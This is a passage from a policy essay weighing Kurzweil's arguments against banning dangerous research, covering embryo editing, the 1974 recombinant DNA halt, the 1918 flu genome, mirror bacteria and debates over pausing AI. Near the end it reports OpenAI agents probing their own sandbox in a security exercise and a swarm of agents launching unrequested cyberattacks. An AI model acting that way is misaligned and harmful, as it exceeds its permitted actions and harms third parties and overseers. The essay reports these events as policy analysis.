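He Jiankui also depended on open research. Other scientists had published CRISPR, the editing method he used, in 2012, and he had trained at American universities. A small team with modest equipment could do the work in 2018 because thousands of people had spent the previous six years improving the method and publishing their results.

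Writing in *Nature* in 2019, several leading scientists proposed a global moratorium under which countries would agree not to allow pregnancies from edited embryos unless certain conditions were met. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, strongly supported the proposal, but other scientists did not. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

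The question returned in May 2025, when three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they warned that it was still far too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. Their members also have a commercial reason to worry, since a scandal over edited babies could damage the reputation of ordinary gene therapy. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the statement has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* says that the practice is already banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the rest of the world.

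That year at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced that they were working towards embryo editing. In November the three organisations repeated their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), which criticises "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice and rejects the claim that the technology is ready. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) again argues for waiting at least ten years, because there is no medical need, nobody has shown that the procedure is safe, and the ethical questions remain open.

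The companies are evidence against the claim that bans push research underground, because they announced their plans while the practice was illegal in their own country. They presumably did so because a company has to attract investors and customers and hopes to see the law changed. To escape a ban, they would be more likely to move to a country without one, where they could work openly. Christine Peterson made the same point about nanotechnology in 2003, and it is a stronger objection to national bans than the possibility of secret laboratories.

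Kurzweil's claim about defenders hardly applies here. A bad clinic could do terrible harm to the children it creates, but it would not threaten everyone else, and nobody needs to edit embryos to defend against people who do. So the case supports his claims that a ban pushes research underground and leaves it to the least scrupulous, but it gives no reason to think that the ban made the world more dangerous.

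### Attackers lose something too

Kurzweil counts what defenders would lose from a ban but leaves out what hidden groups would lose. Such groups depend on open research, as the Soviet programme and He Jiankui both show, so a ban that stops open research also slows them down.

Suppose attackers have a 2 per cent chance each year of mounting a devastating attack, and defences stop 80 per cent of attacks. The yearly risk of disaster is then 0.4 per cent. If a ban halves the defence rate to 40 per cent and leaves the attackers as capable as before, the risk triples to 1.2 per cent, the sort of result Kurzweil predicts. But if the ban also cuts the attackers' chance to 0.5 per cent, the risk falls to 0.3 per cent. With the weaker defences, the ban makes people safer whenever it cuts the attackers' chance below about 0.67 per cent, a third of what it was.

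If attackers have a chance *a* of mounting an attack and defences stop a share *d* of attacks, the risk of a successful attack is *a* × (1 − *d*). A ban helps if it reduces *a* by a larger factor than it increases the share of attacks that get through. The table shows how much this depends on the quality of the defences, assuming that *a* is 2 per cent before the ban and that the ban halves *d*.

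| Attacks stopped without a ban | Attacks stopped with a ban | Increase in the share that gets through | The ban helps if the attackers' chance falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 47.5 per cent | 10.5 times | 0.19 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 40 per cent | 3 times | 0.67 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 1.5 times | 1.33 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 10 per cent | 1.125 times | 1.78 per cent |

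A ban weakens defences, so it endangers people more where those defences work well. Kurzweil's favourite example, the computer virus, probably belongs near the top of the table, where his argument holds. An engineered pandemic probably belongs near the bottom, because even the very fast Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to arrive. Defenders would lose less from a ban there, so it could be worthwhile even if it slowed attackers only a little.

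Kurzweil could fairly answer that the comparison should use the defences people would later have had without a ban. Suppose continued research would have raised the defence rate from 20 to 80 per cent, and a ban keeps it at 20. Four times as many attacks would get through, so to reduce the risk overall, the ban would have to cut the attackers' chance to below a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. But the research that improves defences may also make attackers more capable, so their chance without a ban might by then be well above 2 per cent.

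Nobody has measured how much a ban would slow attackers. The work on tacit knowledge suggests that keeping papers secret would do less than Joy hoped. One controversial influenza experiment took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and an eight-page article could not convey all the skill involved. Closing the laboratories where people learn such skills would slow attackers much more, but it would also slow defenders, who train in the same places.

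Attackers also pick up ideas from public warnings. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that the group had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

### Plant, visibility and published work

Whether a ban makes people safer therefore depends mainly on how large a facility the work requires, how visible that facility is, and how much hidden groups depend on published research.

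A technology that needs a large plant is beyond most terrorists, so a ban has to restrain only governments and big companies. A large plant is not always visible, though. The Soviet programme was enormous, but Smithson explains that biological weapons sites show very little from outside, and that even inside it is hard to tell military from peaceful work. Makers of medicines and dairy products use much of the same equipment. Satellites are therefore far less useful than they are against missiles. (How visible a hidden AI project would be is just as important to proposals for an AI pause.)

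Inspectors on the ground can do better. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors exposed Iraq's biological programme and forced the government to admit to it, despite its great efforts to hide it. They had unusual powers over a defeated country, so their success does not show that Russia or the United States could be made to accept the same inspections. But inspections can help without finding everything. Ouagrham-Gormley supports adding them to the convention because even a delay can derail a programme, especially early on, when its staff are still learning.

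| | Plant required | Visibility | Dependence on published work | Probable effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state's nuclear weapons | Very large | Fairly high | Low for a rich state | Slows most countries |
| A state's biological weapons | Large | Low without inspectors | High at first | Some will cheat, but less effectively |
| A terrorist's engineered pathogen | Small | Very low | Very high | Little on what is already known, more on what is not |
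| Edited babies | Small | Low, unless someone wants credit | Very high | A few break it |
| Molecular assemblers | Large at first | High at first | Very high | Could stop the work for a long time |

If "knowledge alone" will be enough to cause mass destruction, as Joy assumes, attackers will need hardly any equipment. Inspectors would then have almost nothing to look for, and Joy would have no good way of enforcing his ban on attackers. But these attackers would also depend the most on the people who discover the knowledge, so a ban on the discoveries would hurt them more than anyone else.

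A ban would have to come early to work, because nobody can take back a published result. If Kurzweil was right about which pathogens college laboratories could make in the 1980s, it is already too late to ban research into those. If a ban came before anyone knew how to make a weapon, hidden groups would have to make the discoveries themselves, with fewer people and less money than the open laboratories that had stopped.

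## Where does narrow restraint end and broad restraint begin?

Kurzweil thinks narrow bans avoid most of these problems, but he doesn't say how narrow a ban has to be. In his 2005 chapter, he calls the "granularity" of relinquishment the most challenging issue to resolve. Biologists have had to draw the line in practice, for gene splicing in the 1970s, for the genome of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and for mirror bacteria since 2024.

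### The halt to gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment that would have put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. A new enzyme soon made splicing much easier. In June 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

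Berg met six colleagues in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not to defer, any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would have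 to wait.

Kurzweil accepts temporary halts that are "well-defined and targeted", and gives the halt on recombinant DNA experiments as an example. Accounts disagree about how targeted it was. Time's *Doomsday* describes a ban on the experiments that seemed most dangerous, while an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes the suspension of "a large category of experiments". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in general. The wording of the 1974 letter fits Time's description best. But the technology was only a few years old, as Grace notes in a study of the episode. Tumour viruses were among the things biologists most wanted to study with it, so even a narrowly worded halt stopped much of the field's most promising work for a while.

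The pause on some DNA-cloning experiments ended in February 1975, when about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. On the last morning they agreed that work should go on with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five people voted against the final statement. It matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment but still ruled out three kinds of work: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing large volumes of bacteria that might make something harmful. The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. At the strictest level, scientists worked behind airlocks and showered on the way out. For some experiments they also had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli*, of which only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

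Kurzweil gets several details of the moratorium wrong. Gene splicing began around 1972, and Berg's committee called for the moratorium in 1974. Kurzweil writes that splicing began in 1975 and that Berg and Maxine Singer then suggested a moratorium. Singer had co-written the 1973 letter to the Academy and later helped organise Asilomar, but she did not sign the 1974 call. The halt lasted a little over seven months, not ten as Kurzweil says, though ten is about right if one counts until the Academy approved the conference report in May 1975.

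He also says that scientists have followed the guidelines strictly for thirty years without a reported accident. But a San Francisco team broke them in 1977 by using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that the NIH had not yet certified. According to Fredrickson, the NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978 because the dangers had turned out to be much smaller than people feared. The clean record since then therefore shows mainly that the work was fairly safe, and is little evidence of how well strict rules prevent accidents.

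James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the halt "a silly emotional response", according to the history magazine Distillations. He had a point, since, as Fredrickson observes, scientists could learn how dangerous the experiments were only by doing some of them. A version of Kurzweil's complaint that bans deprive defenders of knowledge therefore applies even to this halt, which he approves of. But the episode probably delayed the field by no more than two or three years, and nobody knew in 1974 that the fears would prove excessive.

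The halt worked well, which should also trouble Kurzweil. The National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed it, although the field was competitive and international and no law required them to. The NIH paid for the vast majority of the American work and could later enforce its guidelines by withholding money. Democracies can therefore stop research by means much milder than tyranny, at least for a few months and where governments pay for most of it.

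### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005, a month after Kurzweil's book came out, American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. The journal *Science* required them to put the virus's full genome in a public database. On 9 October, KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) carried his demand that the government take it down. He wanted to limit access to scientists with security clearance, make disclosure a crime, and have Congress keep all such data off public government websites.

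Eight days later he made a milder proposal with Joy in the *New York Times*. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome "extremely foolish" and described the genome as the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They argued that it was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, because making a virus takes no rare materials like plutonium or enriched uranium, and because a virus could kill tens of millions of people, while a bomb in a city might kill a million. They asked scientific organisations to agree on international limits to such publications, and governments to pay for a "new Manhattan Project" on defences against viruses.

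Kurzweil's position on the virus genome is hard to reconcile with his book, where he credits open knowledge with the success against computer viruses and says that the surest way to prevent good defences would be to give up the pursuit of knowledge "in a number of broad areas". He can fairly answer that one genome is not a broad area. He and Joy would also have let scientists publish particular findings, such as a mutation that may partly explain why the virus was so deadly. But he was no longer relying on openness to favour defenders, since he trusted only people cleared by a government with this genome, rather than a whole profession as he had with software.

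Kurzweil might have defended the difference by comparing the 1918 virus with SARS, whose rapid sequencing he praises in the same book. He doesn't draw this distinction, though it is a sensible one. SARS was already spreading when scientists published its genome, so publication gave defenders a test for the virus but was of little use to attackers. The 1918 virus no longer existed outside laboratories, so its genome was much more useful to an attacker.

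Supporters of publication said the work could help scientists detect and defend against future pandemics, including bird flu, then spreading in Asia. They acknowledged that terrorists could in theory use the genome. An American biosecurity advisory board reviewed the research before it appeared and supported publication. The full sequence also lets other laboratories check the results and compare the virus with new strains. A summary of the important mutations is a poor substitute because nobody knows beforehand which ones will matter.

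The genome is still public, and there is no known case of anyone using it in an attack. That is mildly reassuring, but if the feared event is rare and enormous, we can't conclude from twenty-one years without a known attack that the risk was worth taking.

Kurzweil and Joy's objection to publishing the 1918 flu genome is easier to defend than their wider rule, which was to treat the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses "with no less care than designs for nuclear weapons". In January 2020 scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online, and companies began designing vaccines within days. If those companies had first needed a security clearance, the vaccines would have come later and more people would have died.

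A narrower way to deal with the same danger is to screen DNA orders. In 2005 the policy analyst Jonathan Tucker observed that anyone could order DNA made to a chosen sequence. Suppliers can check these orders and refuse dangerous ones, which leaves the knowledge public but makes it harder to use. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative article *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the US government has designed a workable screening system for research it funds, but Congress has yet to extend it to everyone else. That gap matters a great deal because an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding.

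### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules that life depends on could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 scientists expected it to take at least ten more years and a great deal of money.

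Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check. All of them might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could use fewer of the nutrients around it but might still spread. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans (quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*). The scientists asked researchers not to make mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

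Several of these scientists had once hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds because of their own analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Some of them said in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that many breakthroughs had depended on free research, but that they still wanted nobody to pursue this line of research. Like the nanotechnologists who drew up the Foresight guidelines, they were giving up something that nobody could yet build. But some of them had really wanted to build it, so their restraint is better evidence than the nanotechnologists' that scientists will accept a narrow ban.

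Proposals against creating mirror bacteria would still allow mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. Drugs made from these molecules may last longer in the body and provoke fewer immune reactions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that mirror bacteria seem to offer no substantial benefit, whereas nuclear weapons gave a country a strategic advantage. This makes mirror bacteria much easier to give up than most of what Joy feared, and a much weaker test of whether people can refrain from developing a technology they want.

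The danger is still in dispute. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that the chemist David Perrin thought the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many drugs that could help. Nobody can settle this by direct experiment without making the organism, and the first real test might cause the disaster. The biologists of 1974 faced a similar problem, but they could test cautiously with weakened bacteria.

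Researchers also disagree about how much of the preparatory work to restrict. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of an American workshop, defines the concern precisely, as "replication-competent, self-sustaining, mirror-image bacteria". But the World Health Organization warns in its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins could be a key step towards a living cell. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says in MIT Technology Review's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond current science. He and others think it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage research. Zhu has an obvious interest in the answer, but he also knows better than most people how much remains to be done.

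The difficulty with his position is that a ban on the last step gets weaker as people complete the earlier ones. BBC Science Focus explains that the worry comes from two fields advancing together, one in which researchers make mirror molecules and another in which they are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch. There are good reasons to continue both. If both succeed, the banned step might be small enough for a single laboratory to take.

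By 2026 the proposal had wide support but little legal force. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The United States went further in July 2026 with a new policy on dangerous research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such work, reports that the policy rules out re-creating the 1918 virus and, in a footnote, creating mirror organisms (Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). It restricts only federally funded research. Three days after its release, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) said that governments had not yet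 set out their policy responses, which was still largely true.

Kurzweil's preferred remedy, better defences, doesn't look promising against mirror organisms. *Mirror Life* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, concludes that "the only reliable defense is prevention", because containment might be impossible once such an organism exists. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* explains that RAND's researchers want the United States to start by working with China, since a ban among allies alone could provoke a race. They also reject secrecy, because the materials and skills already exist in many countries.

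Defenders can make some progress without a banned organism, though, which Kurzweil's argument about lost tools does not lead one to expect. Scientists at two British universities have proposed detecting mirror life with fluorescent probes, and they could test the principle on ordinary biological samples. UA.News' *Scientists propose method for detecting mirror life* cautions that nobody has yet shown that a complete system would work.

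### What makes a ban narrow?

These cases suggest that a ban is narrow if researchers can tell beforehand what it forbids, people can get most of the benefits another way, and work in the rest of the field can continue.

The first test is harder to pass than it looks. In 1974 the version of Berg's letter in *Nature* left out a word, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson read it as a ban on research he had been doing for years. The American policy of 2026 has a deeper problem. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it largely replaces lists of pathogens with a definition based on outcomes, covering any work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" results such as making a germ spread more easily. The Australian mousepox team could have read that definition and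 gone ahead in good conscience, because they didn't expect to defeat a vaccine. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

A list of restricted work is clear but misses dangers nobody has thought of, as Wain-Hobson points out in defending case-by-case review of doubtful work. A definition based on outcomes covers more, but researchers have to guess what falls under it. People who want to ban superintelligence face the same choice. The problem mostly doesn't arise for mirror bacteria, because they can be defined by what they are made of, without predicting what they will do.

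On the second test, people often find substitutes only because they have to. At Asilomar, the Cambridge biologist Brenner led the discussion of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and biologists began designing safer tools that same night. In 1978 a Californian team made human insulin in bacteria using genes it had built chemically, so the strict rules on human DNA did not apply. A ban may therefore do less harm than it first seems, though nobody should count on finding a substitute.

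The third test considers how long a restraint lasts as well as what it covers. Kurzweil's division into total, broad and fine-grained relinquishment leaves out duration. If a halt stops 60 per cent of a field's work for seven months, the field loses about a third of a year's work. A permanent ban on only 2 per cent of the work would take about seventeen years to cause the same loss. The recombinant DNA halt was tolerable largely because it was short and ended with a meeting. If it had lasted twenty years, it would have held back a large part of modern medicine, and Kurzweil would surely have called it broad.

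| Proposal | Can researchers tell what it forbids? | Can people get the benefits another way? | Does the field survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of gene splicing, 1974 | Mostly | Not at first, but better later | Yes, because the halt was short |
| The 1918 genome, 2005 | Yes | Partly, by sharing it with selected scientists | Yes |
| The genomes of all such viruses | Not without a list | Poorly in an emergency | Yes, but more slowly |
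| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Yes for the cell, no for the steps towards it | Yes, from mirror molecules | Yes, if the ban covers only the cell |
| Joy's essay, 2000 | No | He doesn't say | Uncertain |
| Joy's ban on self-replicating nanotechnology | Fairly well | Probably, from factories that cannot copy themselves | Yes |

Joy's essay fails the first test because it never specifies the forbidden work. That makes the other two hard to apply, since nobody can say what would be lost or how much of each field would remain. If he meant all of genetics, the proposal clearly fails all three tests, since he offered no other way to get the treatments he expected from genetic engineering. The ban on self-replicating nanotechnology that he later described in an e-mail to Kurzweil does much better. His wish to keep pathogen sequences off the internet falls somewhere between the two, depending on how many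 pathogens he meant.

The tests measure how much a ban would make people give up, but a ban that requires little sacrifice may also give little protection. Joy would say that the knowledge itself is the danger, and that a rule that lets the surrounding field flourish will also let researchers work out nearly everything an attacker needs. This objection is serious even for a ban that passes the tests well, such as one on mirror bacteria. People who want to prevent the creation of these bacteria may have to restrict a little more of the preparatory work every few years, making the ban less narrow each time. Kurzweil treats the right level of relinquishment as something people could settle once, but they would have to keep revisiting it where a field keeps moving towards what is banned.

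## The same claims in arguments against pausing AI

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, more than 1,100 people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, calling for an AI pause. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies (Kahn, 2023).

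Kurzweil refused to sign the open letter calling for a pause. He gave his reasons in two short paragraphs in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023), and nearly all of them come from his reply to Joy.

| Kurzweil in April 2023 | His earlier version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "More powerful than GPT-4" is too vague to be practical | Temporary halts are acceptable if they are well defined and targeted | Nothing, except that he thinks this halt fails the test |
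| Those who pause may fall far behind companies or nations that don't | Giving up technological advance is economic suicide | "May fall far behind" is a much milder prediction |
| Medicine, education and renewable energy would suffer | Cancer patients would lose their treatments | The benefits are wider, and he names no particular treatment |
| A "more tailored" approach could meet the safety concerns | Ban a few designs and pay for defences | He no longer says what the measures would be |

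Kurzweil doesn't repeat his old claims that only a worldwide tyranny could enforce a pause and that a pause would drive research underground. He may have left them out to be brief, but neither fits the proposal well. In 2023 only a handful of companies could train a system like GPT-4, and a government can stop them for six months without becoming a tyranny. His remaining objection, that rivals would carry on openly, is closer to what Christine Peterson told Congress in 2003 than to his own warnings about terrorists.

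Kurzweil was right that the letter's criterion was vague. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published within days of the letter and before he wrote his response, had already suggested limiting the total computation in a training run, which most researchers accept as a rough measure of how powerful the resulting system will be. Lawmakers soon adopted the idea. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train, and a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26. Engineers can follow a limit of this kind, so Kurzweil's complaint was more a reason to word the proposal precisely than to abandon the pause.

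The institute also cited the halt to recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, which was Kurzweil's example of an acceptable moratorium. It asked for less than he seems to have thought. Under its proposal, companies could keep selling their existing systems, and nearly all other AI research could continue. Kurzweil might still have preferred something narrower. He didn't describe it, even though he had conceded in 2005 that nothing would give absolute protection against AI as intelligent as people.

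### What people would lose by waiting

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, called the six-month pause a terrible idea and pointed to new uses of AI in education, health care and food. That October, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if an AI that was kept from existing could have prevented them.

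Ng's examples are weak objections to the actual proposal, because schools and hospitals had barely begun to use GPT-4 and could have kept finding uses for it during the pause. Andreessen is right that delay can kill, but he counts only the deaths that faster progress would prevent, not those it might cause, so his argument can't establish whether a particular delay is worthwhile.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shares these hopes but wants developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By the calculation of lives lost to delay, a two-year wait would save more lives than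 it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points, even if AI were about to end all deaths.

Kurzweil's entanglement claim is more convincing for general-purpose AI than it was for genetics, because one model can do both useful and harmful work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own restricted computer systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's computers. OpenAI reported the flaw, and the maintainers released a corrected version. A model trained to find such flaws for defenders would also be able to find them for attackers.

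But a pause on the largest general models would leave much of medical AI unaffected. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less computation to train than GPT-4 did. Defenders would also keep the models they already had. Kurzweil's point about lost tools applies only to the better models they would have had later, and a pause would delay those for attackers too.

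### Would rivals pull ahead?

American officials have relied mostly on the claim about rivals. In May 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control. In September 2026 President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

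In 2023 the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was not long enough for anyone to catch up. That was probably correct at the time, since OpenAI's competitors took most of a year to match GPT-4, but it would be wrong now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. If every leading company stopped for six months, developers of open-weight models could catch up in about four.

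Some people who wanted slower progress also doubted the pause. The blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out that almost no company except OpenAI could have trained anything larger than GPT-4 in the next six months. The others might use that time to rush to build models of GPT-4's size, and OpenAI might then attempt a bigger jump than it had planned to regain its lead. The blog argued that it would be better to require outside tests of every new generation of models, which would burden all the companies.

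Readers of that post summarised an argument by the researcher Matthew Barnett, who feared a sudden jump for another reason. If a ban stopped large training runs while chips and methods kept improving, companies could scale up very quickly once it ended, and fast changes are harder to prepare for than gradual ones. Developers were multiplying the computation in their largest runs by about four each year. To catch up with that trend, they would need one extra doubling after a six-month pause, but an increase of about a thousandfold after five years. Barnett's objection is therefore much stronger against a long ban than against the one the institute proposed. He accepts that a government could lift a long ban in stages, but he thinks a war might make it drop the ban overnight.

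Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) came closest to Kurzweil's original argument, with all three parts of the underground claim that he had dropped from his own letter. Belrose, then a researcher at the AI group EleutherAI, expected illegal laboratories to appear in countries that paused and to rent computing power from countries that had not. She expected the researchers who cared least about safety to move abroad, while those who cared most stayed and obeyed the pause. She also thought safety researchers learn by working with the most advanced models, so a pause would slow them as well.

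Supporters of a pause can answer her last point in a way that Joy could not. Nobody could study a molecular assembler, but safety researchers already have powerful AI systems to work on. Amodei now calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from the weaker models of that time, though Planned Obsolescence had described the same moment as an obvious golden age for safety research. If Amodei is right about today's models, researchers could make good use of a year in which nobody trained a better model.

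In the same essay that lists technologies people declined, Grace objected to treating the contest as an ordinary arms race, in which whoever stops is sure to lose. If the technology might kill the winner too, stopping can be better even if the other side continues. Suppose two countries are equally likely to win a race that has a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that if one stops, the other can take enough care to cut that chance to 10 per cent. If a country values its own safe victory at 1, extinction at 0, and its rival's safe victory at *r*, the expected value of racing is 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5*r*) and that of stopping is 0.9*r*. Stopping is therefore better whenever *r* is more than a half.

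This arithmetic separates the two disagreements fairly well. Vance evidently thinks *r* is close to zero, and a reader who agrees should want to race at these odds, while one who thinks life under a rival's AI would be bad but bearable should not. The result also depends on the rival becoming more careful once it is alone, which nobody can guarantee.

Sources also disagree about how close China is. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced AI chips, and Anthropic says that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. The gap looks much smaller when measured by finished models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile article about Amodei, reports that a model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 4 November came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra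 on one index. A small difference on an index shows that a company can follow closely, but not that it could lead.

AI developers that are behind learn from the leader, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. A follower that only copied would reach the American level within a few months and then have nothing left to copy. Chinese laboratories do plenty of original work, so they would still make some progress, but an American pause would probably shrink the lead by less than the length of the pause.

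### Is the future of AI already written?

Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), its founders argue that people have little control over the course of technology. They cite independent inventions, and civilisations that developed many of the same things without contact with one another. They conclude that full automation will come whatever anyone decides, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for someone else to do so.

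Mechanize makes Kurzweil's inevitability claim with better historical evidence and an obvious commercial interest. The claim has the same weakness as his 2005 version, because even if automation is inevitable, a pause is a proposal about when it comes. Mechanize does have a much stronger case on demand than Kurzweil had with molecular assemblers. Hardly anyone wanted a human clone, but companies already make money from AI, so the technologies people have given up before are only moderately encouraging precedents for a pause.

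The response to the 2023 letter gave some support to the claim about competition. More than 30,000 people signed, but no company paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected any to, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Musk, the best-known person to sign, announced his own AI company in July 2023.

The next public appeal, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, went further and called for a ban on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it. Because the ban has conditions for ending instead of an end date, the worry about what would happen after six months does not apply. But like other bans that name an outcome, it leaves developers unsure which work would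 produce that outcome, and they would have to stop some way short of superintelligence.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because the recipe is simple and others would continue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, took him to be reaffirming his commitment to the race. Semafor summarised the essay more kindly, as a call for democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for international limits on how fast companies develop the most capable AI. Amodei borrowed the phrase for his September essay, by which time he had partly changed his mind about inevitability.

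In September Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for the change. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident named after one of the targets, the AI company Hugging Face. Neither event made competitors easier to restrain, but he now thought the danger was greater, and slowing down no longer seemed impossible to him. This suggests that people could avoid some of what they call inevitable if they accepted significant sacrifices.

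Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping or pausing AI, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. Kurzweil also gave the first two reasons, but the third replaces his premise about tyranny and is far more optimistic than anything he wrote about advanced AI in 2005. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. But if authoritarian states would carry on, his first reason would still apply, and he doesn't explain why it would no longer be decisive.

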